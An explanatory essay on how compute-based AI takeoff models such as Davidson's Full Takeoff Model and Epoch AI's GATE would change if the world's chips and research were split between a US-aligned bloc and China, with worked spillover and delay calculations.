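# Two-bloc versions of compute-based AI takeoff models: does frontier progress follow world compute or the larger bloc?

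## How Davidson's model and GATE work, and where they assume one world

Compute-based takeoff models are economic simulations that forecast how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance, based mainly on how much computation its developers have. Tom Davidson published one, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023 through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The research institute Epoch AI published another, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in 2025. Both use world totals for AI chips and research. But the chips are split between a US-aligned bloc and China, and neither can freely use the other's. Does the most advanced AI then improve at a pace set by the world's chips, or by those of the larger bloc?

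The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China, while China is building its own chip industry. The two sides' chip supplies can therefore grow at different rates, and a developer on one side cannot count on getting chips from the other.

A *bloc* is a group of countries and firms that can pool chips. The two blocs here are the US-aligned bloc and China. The *compute stock* of a bloc, or of the world, is the total computing capacity of the AI chips it has in use. The larger bloc's *share*, s, is its fraction of the world's compute stock, and s also denotes its fraction of the world's research input. Training an AI model is a long calculation, which developers measure in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). The *largest training run* is the computation used to train the most heavily trained model at a given time.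 *Effective compute* is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and *frontier speed* is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, wherever that run takes place. A bloc's *lag* is the number of months its best models take to reach a given capability after the other bloc's models do. The *spillover*, σ, is the fraction of one bloc's research that is as useful to the other bloc as the other bloc's own research, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full pooling).

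### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the length of *takeoff*, the time from when AI could automate 20% of cognitive work to when it could automate all of it. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts as automatable once organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority and there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task now. The estimate is calculated like a journey time, as a distance divided by a speed.

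The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks rather than a fifth of them. Davidson estimates it at about 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence for this estimate is thin. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times more training compute than its predecessor, GPT-2. If two more increases of that size would take AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them, the distance is about 5 orders of magnitude. Correlations between brain size and IQ in humans suggest about 2. In Davidson's central scenario, with 2020 algorithms, it takes 10^32 FLOP to train AI that can do a fifth of tasks and 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all of them.

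The speed is frontier speed. Effective compute in the largest run is a product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The growth rate of the whole is therefore the sum of the three factors' growth rates. (Davidson uses continuous rates, so 100% a year means multiplication by e, about 2.7.) He expects all three factors to grow faster after "wake up", when governments and investors grasp AI's economic value. In the model, this happens when AI could automate about 6% of tasks.

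Dollars spent on the run have two parts of their own. One is the total number of chips in the world, the other the fraction of them that a single run uses. The full *Takeoff speeds report*, of which the 2023 article is the summary, expresses them in two stock equations:

global FLOP next year = global FLOP this year + world product × fraction of world product spent on chips × FLOP per dollar

largest training run = global FLOP × fraction of global FLOP used on the largest run

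World product is the output of the world economy. In the first equation, each year's chip production adds to the existing stock, so the stock lags when production speeds up. Davidson estimates the stock by assuming it equals two years of production, so one more year at the same output would raise it by half. He does not separate chips used for AI from other chips, which he considers a weakness of the model.

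Both software efficiency and FLOP per dollar come out of research, and for research Davidson uses a theory that economists call *semi-endogenous growth*: research drives progress, but each further gain needs more research than the last. In its usual form, up to a constant,

growth in efficiency per year = (efficiency)^φ × (research effort)^λ

where "growth" means the absolute increase. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. The *parallelisation exponent* λ measures how much useful output rises when more people work at the same time: with λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the output, and below 1 some of it goes to waste because researchers duplicate one another or get in each other's way. If λ = 1, the equation implies that efficiency rises with cumulative research raised to the power r = 1/(1−φ). This r is the *returns to research*, the number of times efficiency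 doubles when cumulative research input doubles. A lower r means that ideas run out faster. At r = 1.25 each doubling of efficiency takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before, and at r = 5.2 only 1.14 times as much.

Those two values are Davidson's central estimates for software and hardware. For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* divides the annual growth in graphics processors' FLOP per dollar between 2006 and 2022 (28%) by the annual growth in cumulative spending on semiconductor research (5.4%), which gives 5.2. The evidence for the software figure is weaker. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 52% a year. The number of people publishing computer-vision papers, adjusted for salaries, suggests that research input grew by about 20% a year, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. Davidson halves this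 ratio because he argues that researchers get faster feedback on a familiar image benchmark than on a task nobody has yet accomplished, and he lets the value range from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. The data determine only the product of r and λ, so a reader who lowers λ because they think parallel research is wasteful has to raise r to compensate.

What turns this into a model of takeoff is the feedback from automation to research. As the largest run grows, AI can do more of the tasks in software and hardware research, which raises research input, which makes the next run larger still in effective terms. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the tasks in software research. In the simplest version of the model,

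research input = (human researchers)^(1−f) × (effective compute running AI researchers)^f

As automation goes from none to full, the input that counts shifts from human effort alone to compute alone. Davidson expects human effort to grow by about 25% a year after wake-up and effective compute by about 100%, so AI's contribution (f × 100%) overtakes that of rising human effort once f passes a quarter.

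The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates what happens after that with a calculation. If 1,000 fully capable AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips take one year to double the cumulative stock of software research, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, and the same chips can then run that many times more AI researchers. With r = 1.25, the factor is 2.4. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but 2,400 researchers finish it in about ten months. Progress keeps accelerating as long as r exceeds 1 (or, where parallel work is wasteful, as long as r × λ exceeds 1). Below that threshold, it slows unless the chip stock grows.

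The full model is less explosive than this because some tasks are bottlenecks. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account, describes its core as three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each, an abundant input can only partly make up for a scarce one. Hardware research needs machines and laboratories, which no amount of AI can replace. In software research, the scarce input is physical computation for experiments. Davidson reports that, without automation, a toy calculation gives a takeoff of 8 years and the full model gives 12. Adding automation shortens the full model's takeoff to 5 years.

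### Five places where a world total enters

None of these equations contains a country. No two-bloc version of either model seems to be in print, so a division of the world has to begin with the places where the Full Takeoff Model uses a sum over everyone. There are five, with values from the *Takeoff speeds report*:

| Where it enters | World quantity | Central values |
|---|---|---|
| Chip investment | World product × fraction spent on chips | Spending grows 22% a year after wake-up, to at most 10% of world product |
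| Largest training run | Fraction of global FLOP | At most about 10% of a year's global FLOP |
| AI researchers that can be run | Fraction of global effective compute | About 10% for software research after wake-up |
| Human research workforce | One worldwide pool of software researchers | 1.6 million in 2022, growing 25% a year after wake-up |
| Hardware research | World spending on semiconductor research | About $80 billion in 2022, growing 17% a year after wake-up |

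Davidson's own description of these inputs is "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and some are off by more than a guess ought to be. He derived the 1.6 million software researchers by multiplying world population by software research's fraction of world product, and notes that the true number is 10 to 100 times lower. (It matters little to his results, since the size of training runs nearly always holds automation back before the supply of AI workers does.)

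Davidson bases the 22% for chip investment on how fast a fabrication plant can be built, how fast munitions output grew in the Second World War, and the revenue growth of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. He cautions that a single firm can grow faster than its industry by taking customers and engineers from rivals, so TSMC's growth is an uncertain guide to the industry's. Similarly, world growth is an uncertain guide to the growth of one bloc. World chip production might rise by 22% a year while one bloc's rises by 10% and the other's by 60%, and the equation would not distinguish this from equal growth in both.

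Splitting the world's chips between two blocs affects the largest training run most when that run is already close to the maximum fraction of the chips it can use. In 2022, Davidson thought the largest run could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold by using more of the existing chips, up to a limit of, for example, 30% of the world's computing capacity for four months. He expected this room for growth to shrink to between 10-fold and 100-fold by 2030. Until developers reach the limit, they can enlarge their runs faster than the stock of chips grows, and the size of the other bloc's stock makes little difference to them.

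Suppose, purely for illustration, that the larger bloc holds half the world's stock and that the largest run can use only that bloc's chips. The run starts out at the same size as in an undivided world, but it takes up twice as large a fraction of the chips within reach. If that fraction grows at 75% a year (Davidson's figures for it vary between 72% and 110%), the run reaches its ceiling about eleven months sooner. From then on it is half as large as the undivided world's run would be, and it grows exactly as fast as the bloc's own stock:

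growth of the bloc's stock = growth of the world's stock + growth of s

If the share stays constant, the last term is zero and the larger bloc's run grows at the world's rate. The division then causes a one-off delay rather than a permanent slowdown. Davidson expected growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after the ceiling, before any speed-up from automation. At that pace, halving the stock sets the frontier back by about nine months. The bloc's growth rate differs from the world's only while its share is changing. This reasoning covers physical computation but not research.

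Any number of developers can use a training method once they know it, unlike a chip, which can serve only one user at a time. The Full Takeoff Model has one level of software efficiency for the whole world, and an improvement takes effect immediately on all existing chips. AI researchers running on chips in Beijing add to the same store of knowledge as human researchers in San Francisco, so the spillover σ is 1 by construction. If σ were lower, the larger bloc would lose part of the other side's human research and part of the research that AI does on the other side's chips, and the loss of AI research would grow as automation proceeds. Computation for experiments, which the model draws from the world's stock, would also be divided between the blocs.

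Hardware research has an additional step, because new knowledge about chips adds computing capacity only after factories have used it to make chips. The model includes this step by adding production to the stock each year and allowing an optional delay between a chip's design and its manufacture. But it uses a single value of FLOP per dollar for everyone, which fits a world market where all buyers can get the best chip. If one bloc cannot buy that chip, FLOP per dollar differs between the blocs, and a dollar of chip investment adds less to that bloc's stock than to the other's, even if engineers in both have read the same papers.

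### GATE and its single planner

In both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), effective compute drives automation and automation drives growth, but the models differ in who invests and why. In Davidson's model, investment grows at rates he chose by hand, which switch at wake-up. *GATE* derives investment from an optimisation over the whole future.

GATE has three modules. The AI development module converts spending on chips, factories, data centres, and hardware and software research into a stock of effective compute. It includes costs for expanding the stock too quickly and limits such as energy supply, and it divides the stock between training larger models and running copies of existing ones. In the automation module, training compute determines what fraction of tasks AI can perform, and the compute used to run trained models determines how many "digital workers" are available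 for those tasks. The module has two extreme cases for the people whose tasks AI takes over: either they all move to the remaining tasks or they all leave the labour force permanently. The third module is a standard growth model in which labour, AI and capital produce the world's output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

In GATE, one benevolent social planner makes all the decisions. The planner chooses how much the world saves and how to divide the savings among chips, research and ordinary capital, so as to maximise the present value of one representative household's consumption. In the basic version, the planner also has perfect foresight. Economists often use a planner to solve growth models, and Epoch AI does so here "to avoid making potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". *GATE* leaves simulations with other market structures to later work, and identifies the markets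 for effective compute and for hardware and software ideas as the ones that need them.

A division into blocs would break up those two markets, and the planner makes GATE harder to divide than Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. In Davidson's model, one could in principle split each world total in two and keep the investment rules. In GATE, a single planner who owned both blocs' chips would send them wherever they added most to the household's consumption, and would have no reason to pay for the same discovery twice or to train a second frontier model because the first belonged to a rival. Two blocs therefore need two planners, each with its own household and each choosing investment knowing that the other is choosing too. This makes the problem a game whose solution depends on what the two sides want from AI besides consumption.

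Two features of GATE could partly support a two-bloc version. Epoch AI describes the AI development module as autonomous and easy to embed in other models, so one could run it twice, once for each bloc's stock of chips. An optional add-on also accounts for the benefits of research that its funders do not capture. It replaces the planner with a "myopic" one who undervalues research by an amount the user sets and therefore invests too little in it. A bloc whose discoveries leak to its rival might behave similarly. But the add-on still assumes a single stock of chips and a single body of knowledge, so it can represent the weaker incentive to invest but not the split into two blocs.

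### Several actors in the models' stated limitations

Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that the world acts as one, and both list what their models leave out. Davidson's list of main limitations includes delays in deploying AI after it is developed, delays in moving workers to new tasks, possible jumps in capability, and the role of data and training environments as an input alongside computation. The last item on the list is the closest to the issue of rival blocs. Davidson does not model actors' incentives to invest in training runs and research, and instead makes what he calls "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes at wake-up. This limitation concerns how much the world spends, and the list does not mention who can use whose chips.

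The limitations Epoch AI lists in the introduction to *GATE* are of the same kind. The model omits data as an input, reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, uses a fixed set of tasks, leaves out productivity growth outside AI and treats consumer demand simply. Apart from the remark on market structure, none of the limitations concerns competition between developers or between states.

The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses several actors to explain why its result matters, but doesn't include them in the calculation. Davidson argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so fewer actors will matter and one of them is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. If software progress feeds on itself, a small lead in time could become a large lead in capability shortly after full automation. He also imagines a single large actor buying most of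 a year's output from TSMC or from the chip designer Nvidia and enlarging the biggest training run 100-fold. In each case, causation runs only from the speed of takeoff to the distribution of power. A two-bloc model would also have to include the effect of the distribution of chips and knowledge on the speed of takeoff.

Davidson's sensitivity analysis suggests where that effect might be largest. When he moved each parameter from a cautious to an aggressive value, takeoff speed changed most with the computation needed for full automation, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for parallel research (λ), and the returns to software research. The last two determine how much a developer loses when it can learn from fewer researchers.

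### The forecasts of 2023 and their revision

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations of the Full Takeoff Model, drawing parameters from his ranges of uncertainty. The median date at which AI could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance of a date before 2030 and at least a 10% chance of one after 2100. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% of the runs that reached full automation by 2100 had takeoffs of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly later and slower medians, 2045 and 3.6 years. A second set of simulations lowered the median requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, which gave an earlier median date, 2034, and a shorter median takeoff, 1.7 years. After adjusting for what the model omits, Davidson personally estimated a median takeoff of 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance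 of more than 20 years.

A re-estimate from early 2025 kept the structure of Davidson's model but updated two inputs that had become outdated. The first was the growth rate of effective compute. Epoch AI had found that the compute used in leading training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was rising about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original model. This change alone moved full automation from 2040, the date in the model's interactive version, to late 2034. The second was the starting point. If the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP of effective compute instead of 10^36. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the date was late 2028. After accounting for the rising cost of training runs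 and a range of scenarios from 2026 to 2035, the mean was 2030.

Of the two changes, the growth in computation and algorithms deserves more trust because it is based on measurement, although the algorithmic part is much less certain. The 2.5% is a judgement, loosely informed by tests in which AI systems matched human researchers on engineering tasks of a few hours. The model converts it into a requirement for full automation using the same uncertain gap between partial and full automation that Davidson had to guess.

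The measured rates describe the most heavily trained models as developers actually built them, so they already include any slowdown that the division of chips between blocs had caused by then. They are a weaker guide to the years ahead. Training runs that grow four- to fivefold a year will soon be using as large a fraction of the chip stock as they can, and after that they can grow no faster than the stock their developers can reach. Halving that accessible stock delays progress by about nine months if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and by a little over three months if it grows 12-fold. The actual delay in the second case would be longer, because the halving takes full effect only when runs can't take a larger fraction of the stock, and by then growth has already slowed.

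## Dividing AI research

The larger bloc cannot use the chips in a rival's data centres, but it may be able to use discoveries made there. Its engineers can read the papers, analyse published models or hire people who worked on them. The growth of the bloc's software efficiency, the factor in effective compute that comes from better algorithms, therefore depends on how much of the rival's research reaches it.

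One extra term adapts Davidson's research equation to two blocs. (The adaptation, and the results that follow from it, do not appear in his work.) Suppose that the larger bloc also has the most advanced AI, so that it is the leader. Let A be its software efficiency and dA/dt the increase in A per year:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^φ

E = world research input × [s + σ(1 − s)]

The constant δ sets the overall pace, and λ and φ are again the exponents for parallel work and past discoveries. The term in square brackets is the leader's *effective share*, which is its own fraction of the world's research, s, plus the part of the rival's fraction that is as useful to the leader as its own research.

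If the leader can use all of its rival's research (σ = 1), the bracket equals 1 and the equation reduces to Davidson's single-world model. If it can use none (σ = 0), the bracket equals s, the leader's own share of world research. A leader that does three quarters of the world's research and can use half of its rival's has an effective share of 0.875.

The spillover term σ can also represent a delay, since a rival's ideas often reach the leader eventually. If the world's research input grows at a rate n and the rival's results take τ years to reach the leader, the results arriving today date from a time when research input was e^(−nτ) times its current level. The delay therefore has the same effect as a spillover of σ = e^(−nτ). When research input grows by 25% a year, a six-month delay corresponds to a σ of 0.88 and a one-year delay to 0.78. These values are upper limits, since the leader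 may make the same discovery before the rival's arrives.

### Human researchers and harder discoveries

Suppose that the two blocs shared all their research until today and share none from now on, while the world's human research input keeps growing at the steady rate n. Dividing the research equation by A gives

growth rate of A = δ × E^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

At the split, E falls to s times its previous value. A doesn't change, because no existing knowledge is lost. Growth therefore falls immediately to s^λ times its previous rate.

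If φ is below 1, growth then recovers. Each advance makes the next one harder, so a leader that advances more slowly also reaches harder problems more slowly, while its research input still grows at the rate n. Growth returns towards λn/(1−φ), the same rate as in an undivided world, because that rate depends on the growth of research input but not on its size. The leader's software efficiency remains permanently lower, however, settling at s^(λr) times the undivided level, where r = 1/(1−φ) is the returns to research.

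Suppose s = 0.75, λ = 1 and research input grows by 25% a year. Let r be 2.5, the ratio Davidson obtained from image-classification data before halving it to reach his central estimate. In an undivided world, software efficiency then grows by 62.5% a year (2.5 × 25%). Just after the split, the leader's efficiency grows by 47% a year.

With λ = 1, software efficiency is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power r. If cumulative research is 1 on the day of the split, it reaches 1.65 two years later in the undivided world. The leader adds three quarters of that increase and reaches 1.49, which is 90% of the undivided figure. Raising 0.90 to the power r = 2.5 gives 0.77, so the leader's software efficiency is about 23% below the undivided path. By then its efficiency is growing at 52% a year, a partial recovery, and the shortfall continues to widen towards 51% at a slowing rate.

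Losing half of one's software efficiency sounds severe, but when efficiency grows by 62.5% a year it amounts to 14 months of progress. The general formula is short:

eventual delay = ln(1/s) ÷ n

This is the time the world's research input takes to grow by a factor of 1/s. A leader working alone with three quarters of the world's research input does as much research as the whole world did 14 months earlier, and in the long run its software is also 14 months behind. Neither λ nor φ affects the delay. With Davidson's central r of 1.25, growth drops from 31% to 23% a year and the shortfall after two years is only 12%, but the eventual delay is still 14 months.

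For other shares and spillovers, the effective share takes the place of s. The following table keeps r = 2.5, λ = 1 and 25% growth in research input:

| Leader's share, s | Spillover, σ | Effective share | Software growth just after the split | Software level after two years | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 56% a year | 10% below | 5 months |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 55% a year | 12% below | 6 months |
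| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 47% a year | 23% below | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 31% a year | 42% below | 33 months |

The delay is sensitive to n. If research input grew by 10% a year instead of 25%, a leader with three quarters of the research would end up almost three years behind the undivided path. Isolation therefore causes a shorter delay when the leader is expanding its own research quickly.

The smaller bloc loses far more. Its effective share is (1 − s) + σs, and its eventual lag behind the leader in software is

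lag = ln(leader's effective share ÷ smaller bloc's effective share) ÷ n

With s = 0.75 and 25% growth, this gives a lag of 4.4 years in complete isolation, 16 months at σ = 0.5 and about 5 months at σ = 0.8. If the smaller bloc's software trails by much less than isolation would imply, either ideas are crossing between the blocs or its share of the research is larger than it looks. But a short lag is most directly evidence that ideas reach the smaller bloc, while the leader's speed depends on ideas flowing the other way. The formula uses the same σ for both directions, though the two flows could differ greatly if only one bloc publishes.

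### Permanent and temporary slowdowns

If φ equals 1, past discoveries help new ones just enough to keep growth from slowing, and A drops out of the formula for the growth rate. The leader's growth therefore stays at s^λ times the undivided rate for as long as the division lasts, and its delay relative to an undivided world grows without limit. With constant research input, s = 0.75 and λ = 1, the leader needs four years to achieve what an undivided world would achieve in three, and eight years for what would take six.

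Economists studied this case before anyone applied it to AI. In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) ask what happens when two similar, developed, previously isolated economies begin to exchange goods or ideas. They find that integration can permanently raise the world's growth rate, as long as it lets the two economies exploit increasing returns to scale in research. In their first model, research depends on skilled people and existing knowledge, so exchanging ideas raises long-run growth, but trade in goods alone does not, because it gives researchers no new ideas to build on. In their second model, research uses the same kinds of equipment as the rest of the economy, so trade in goods can speed up research even if the economies don't share ideas.

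Both the supply of good researchers and the supply of computation limit AI research to some extent. If good researchers are the scarce input, papers and published models matter most, and a ban on chip exports has little effect on the world's supply of ideas. If research needs a lot of computation, restricting trade in chips slows it even when all findings are openly shared.

Rivera-Batiz and Romer also looked at the reverse process in a companion paper on trade restrictions. They divide the effect on world growth into three parts. Two, which they call integration and redundancy, always slow growth. The third, the movement of resources between activities, can slow growth or speed it up. For similar regions such as Europe and North America, the first two dominate, so moving away from free trade lowers world growth. A later paper, *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth Revisited*, disputes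 part of this. It considers two identical countries with imperfect competition in one of the traded goods, and concludes that trade in goods harms long-run growth unless the countries also exchange ideas. The two papers disagree about trade in goods but agree that exchanging ideas raises growth.

A permanent effect of this kind requires φ = 1, an assumption the economist Charles Jones objected to in 1992, in work published in 1995. Kremer (1993) describes the objection in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. With φ = 1, a larger population would mean faster technological growth, but productivity growth stayed constant or fell in the decades after the Second World War while the population kept rising. Jones considered φ below 1 more plausible. In that case steady growth equals n/(1−φ) (with λ = 1), where n is population growth, and a one-off change in the number of researchers alters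 the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Kremer leaves some room for φ = 1, since economic growth has risen over the very long run, and he suggests that its stability after the war may have had temporary causes.

The estimates for AI software support Jones. Davidson's range for r, 0.8 to 5, corresponds to values of φ between −0.25 and 0.8. The estimates come from short runs of data, but none is close to the infinite r that φ = 1 would require. A split in research therefore lowers the leader's level of software without permanently slowing its growth.

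This difference matters less for takeoff than for economic history. In the example with s = 0.75, the leader's growth is still 14% below the undivided rate three years after the split, so it has recovered less than half of the initial drop. Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years. If a split came at the start of such a takeoff, the theoretically temporary slowdown would be close to permanent for the leader.

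### Regions that lost contact after the last ice age

The exchange of ideas has rarely stopped altogether. Kremer needed cases where it had because, as he notes, even an arbitrarily slow exchange breaks the connection between a country's own population and its technology. In his example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses technologies invented by at least as many people.

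Kremer's model assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows in proportion to population. It adds the Malthusian assumption that technology limits how many people the land can support. More people then produce more technology, which supports more people, so the population's growth rate rises with its size. World figures fit this pattern until recently. In his data, the population was about 4 million in 10,000 BC and growing 0.0045% a year, 425 million in 1500 and growing 0.25%, and 3 billion in 1960 and growing 2%. Since then growth has levelled off.

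To test whether population drives technology, Kremer compared regions that lost contact with one another when the last ice age ended around 12,000 years ago. *More people, more ideas*, by Collins, lists five of them in descending order of population: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. Kremer's ranking of the first four by their technology in 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, has the same order (quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*). The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities, agriculture and calendars. Mainland Australia, with its hunter-gatherers, came third, and Tasmania came fourth because it lacked even some of the mainland's tools, including the boomerang and bone needles.

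Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than population. The Old World had more land, more varied climates and more plants and animals that people could domesticate, any of which could have raised both its population and its technology. Causation also runs in both directions in Kremer's model, so a large population in 1500 is partly a result of good technology. He tries to avoid this problem by comparing initial populations, but the estimates for the period just after the ice age are rough and based largely on land area.

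Tasmania fits the model less well than its place in the ranking suggests. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) describes a 2004 study by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, relying on a magazine article about it. According to Henrich, the first Tasmanians arrived with sophisticated tools, but their descendants lost them because a population of about 4,000 was too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. In Kremer's equation, a small population invents slowly but never loses technology. In Henrich's explanation, knowledge disappears when the population is below a threshold. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence about rival AI developers, since two blocs with written records and many thousands of engineers each are far above any such threshold.

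Even without these problems, the comparison would be little evidence of how fast the leader progresses. It shows small regions falling behind a large one. A two-bloc model of takeoff also has to predict how much the larger bloc loses by being cut off from the smaller one, and Kremer had no undivided world to compare with the Old World. The ranking also doesn't distinguish φ = 1 from φ below 1, because the larger region ends up ahead in both cases. The evidence does support the milder claim that isolation leaves the smaller side a long way behind.

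### When AI does the research

Human research input grows at a rate that depends on training and hiring. Once AI systems do the research, the input rises with software efficiency itself, which is Kremer's feedback loop with AI researchers in place of people. For an isolated leader with a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to s × A, where s is now its share of the chips that run AI researchers, and the research equation becomes

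dA/dt = constant × s^λ × A^(λ+φ)

If λ + φ exceeds 1, growth accelerates as A rises, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. (This is Davidson's condition r × λ > 1 in another form.) Real software would reach physical limits first, but the date at which the equation runs away is a convenient marker. Its distance from the starting point is

time to runaway = 1 ÷ [(λ + φ − 1) × initial growth rate]

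The split multiplies the initial growth rate by s^λ, so it multiplies the time to runaway by s^(−λ). Suppose that AI takes over all research when software in an undivided world is growing by 62.5% a year, with λ = 1 and r = 2.5 as before. Runaway growth then comes after 2.7 years in the undivided world and after 3.6 years for a leader with three quarters of the chips, a difference of 11 months. If the chip stock grows by 50% a year instead of staying fixed, the times fall to 1.7 and 2.0 years, and the difference falls to four months.

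The returns to research matter much more than the split does. With Davidson's central r of 1.25 and fixed chips, the same calculation gives 16 years for the undivided world and 21 for the isolated leader. The value of r determines whether a runaway takes a few years or decades, and the split adds a third to that time.

A partial spillover also helps the leader less in this case than the effective share suggests. The rival's AI researchers run on its own software, so if that software falls behind, each of its chips runs fewer or weaker researchers. The research that could spill over then shrinks relative to the leader's own, and the effective share falls from s + σ(1 − s) towards s. The rival remains a useful source of ideas only if it keeps up, for instance by copying the leader's methods.

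Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate this phase in more detail for the research organisation Forethought. Their simulation starts when AI takes over all the research at an AI company, with 30 AI systems of equal ability for each human researcher, working at 30 times human speed. They hold the stock of chips constant and let software improve itself:

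dS/dt = constant × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, so 1 − β corresponds to φ. R is research input, which combines cognitive labour L and experimental compute C. L is proportional to S, and the exponent α is the weight of labour. Each doubling of S takes less time than the last if this model's version of r, defined as λα/β, exceeds 1.

This r already includes the losses from parallel work and from the limited supply of experiments, unlike Davidson's earlier r. Davidson and Houlden put its median at 1.2 and its range at 0.4 to 3.6, with λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. In the earlier notation, those values mean φ = 0.75 and 1/(1−φ) = 4. Multiplying 4 by λ and α gives 1.2 again.

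They reach 1.2 through a series of adjustments, most of them judgements. They start from 1.4, a value from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision. They double it because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. They then lower it to 3 because computation for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger systems on which to find easy improvements. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns worsen as software approaches its limits. Their range gives a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates at first.

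Splitting the chips reduces both inputs in their model. An isolated leader with a fraction s of the world's chips can run only s times as many AI researchers and experiments as it could with all the chips, so R is multiplied by s whatever the value of α. Each doubling of software then takes s^(−λ) times as long. With their λ of 0.6, a leader with three quarters of the chips takes 19% longer to complete the whole process, and a leader with half takes 52% longer.

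19% is small compared with the other uncertainties. Davidson and Houlden think full automation could initially speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Slowing the leader's progress by 16% should lower those probabilities a little, but it hardly changes the range of plausible outcomes.

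Their scenario also raises the question of whether research is divided between companies as well as between blocs. Its AI researchers work inside a single company, but the model is calibrated to recent rates of progress across the whole field. If leading companies in the same bloc keep their methods from one another, the most advanced developer has a smaller effective share than its bloc, and cutting off the other bloc removes only part of the outside research that developer used to draw on.

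### Chips for experiments

So far s has stood for a single share of research. But research needs both people and computation, and a bloc's share of researchers can differ greatly from its share of chips. With Davidson and Houlden's central weight of one half for each, an isolated leader's share of research input is the square root of the product of its two shares.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has half of the world's researchers and 80% of its chips. Its research input is √(0.5 × 0.8), or 63% of what the world would have if every researcher had access to every chip. The rival's is √(0.5 × 0.2), or 32%, which brings the total to 95%. So even with full spillover of ideas, the world loses 5% of its research input, because some of the leader's chips would add more to research if the rival's researchers had them. Similarly, in Rivera-Batiz and Romer's second model, restricting trade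 in equipment slows research by itself.

In the same example, the leader loses less from isolation as AI takes over the work of human researchers. Its share of research labour moves from its share of human researchers (50%) to its share of chips (80%), and its share of research input rises from 63% to 80%. A leader with a larger share of the researchers than of the chips would lose more from isolation as research was automated.

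The relative weight of chips and people is uncertain. Most of Davidson and Houlden's evidence is AI researchers' answers to hypothetical questions. In one survey, five researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if cognitive labour for research rose 900-fold (30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast) while computation stayed the same. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, a mean of 5 implies that software would progress 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the corresponding figure was 28.

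A tenfold or 28-fold gain from 900 times the labour implies that software progress rises roughly with the cube root or the square root of labour. Progress could fall short of proportional growth because computation for experiments is scarce or because parallel work is partly wasted, and the survey data cannot separate these causes. In a two-bloc model, a shortage of computation makes the leader's chips more important, while waste makes additional research less important in either bloc.

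Researchers answered a more direct question about compute in a second set of interviews, conducted for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. They thought that with a tenth of the compute their progress would be 40% slower. At face value, a bloc with a tenth as much compute per researcher would still progress at 60% of the other bloc's pace per researcher. Davidson and Houlden's central parameters imply a somewhat larger slowdown, of about half. On either figure, a bloc with few chips and many good researchers could contribute a far larger share of the world's research than its share of the chips, and the leader would lose correspondingly more by being cut off from it.

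There is good reason to doubt that these answers apply to large differences in compute, because the samples are small and the respondents were imagining conditions they had not worked under. Davidson and Houlden also observe that the most informative experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips can shrink its small experiments but may be unable to run the large ones.

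A related weakness of the formula for R is that it assumes labour can always make up for scarce computation, though at a worsening rate. Davidson and Houlden call this an important assumption. If experiments are closer to indispensable, adding researchers eventually stops helping, and research input depends on chips alone. The isolated leader in the example would then have 80% of the world's research input even before automation. In general, a bloc's share of research follows its share of chips more closely when computation limits research more.

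### Duplicated effort

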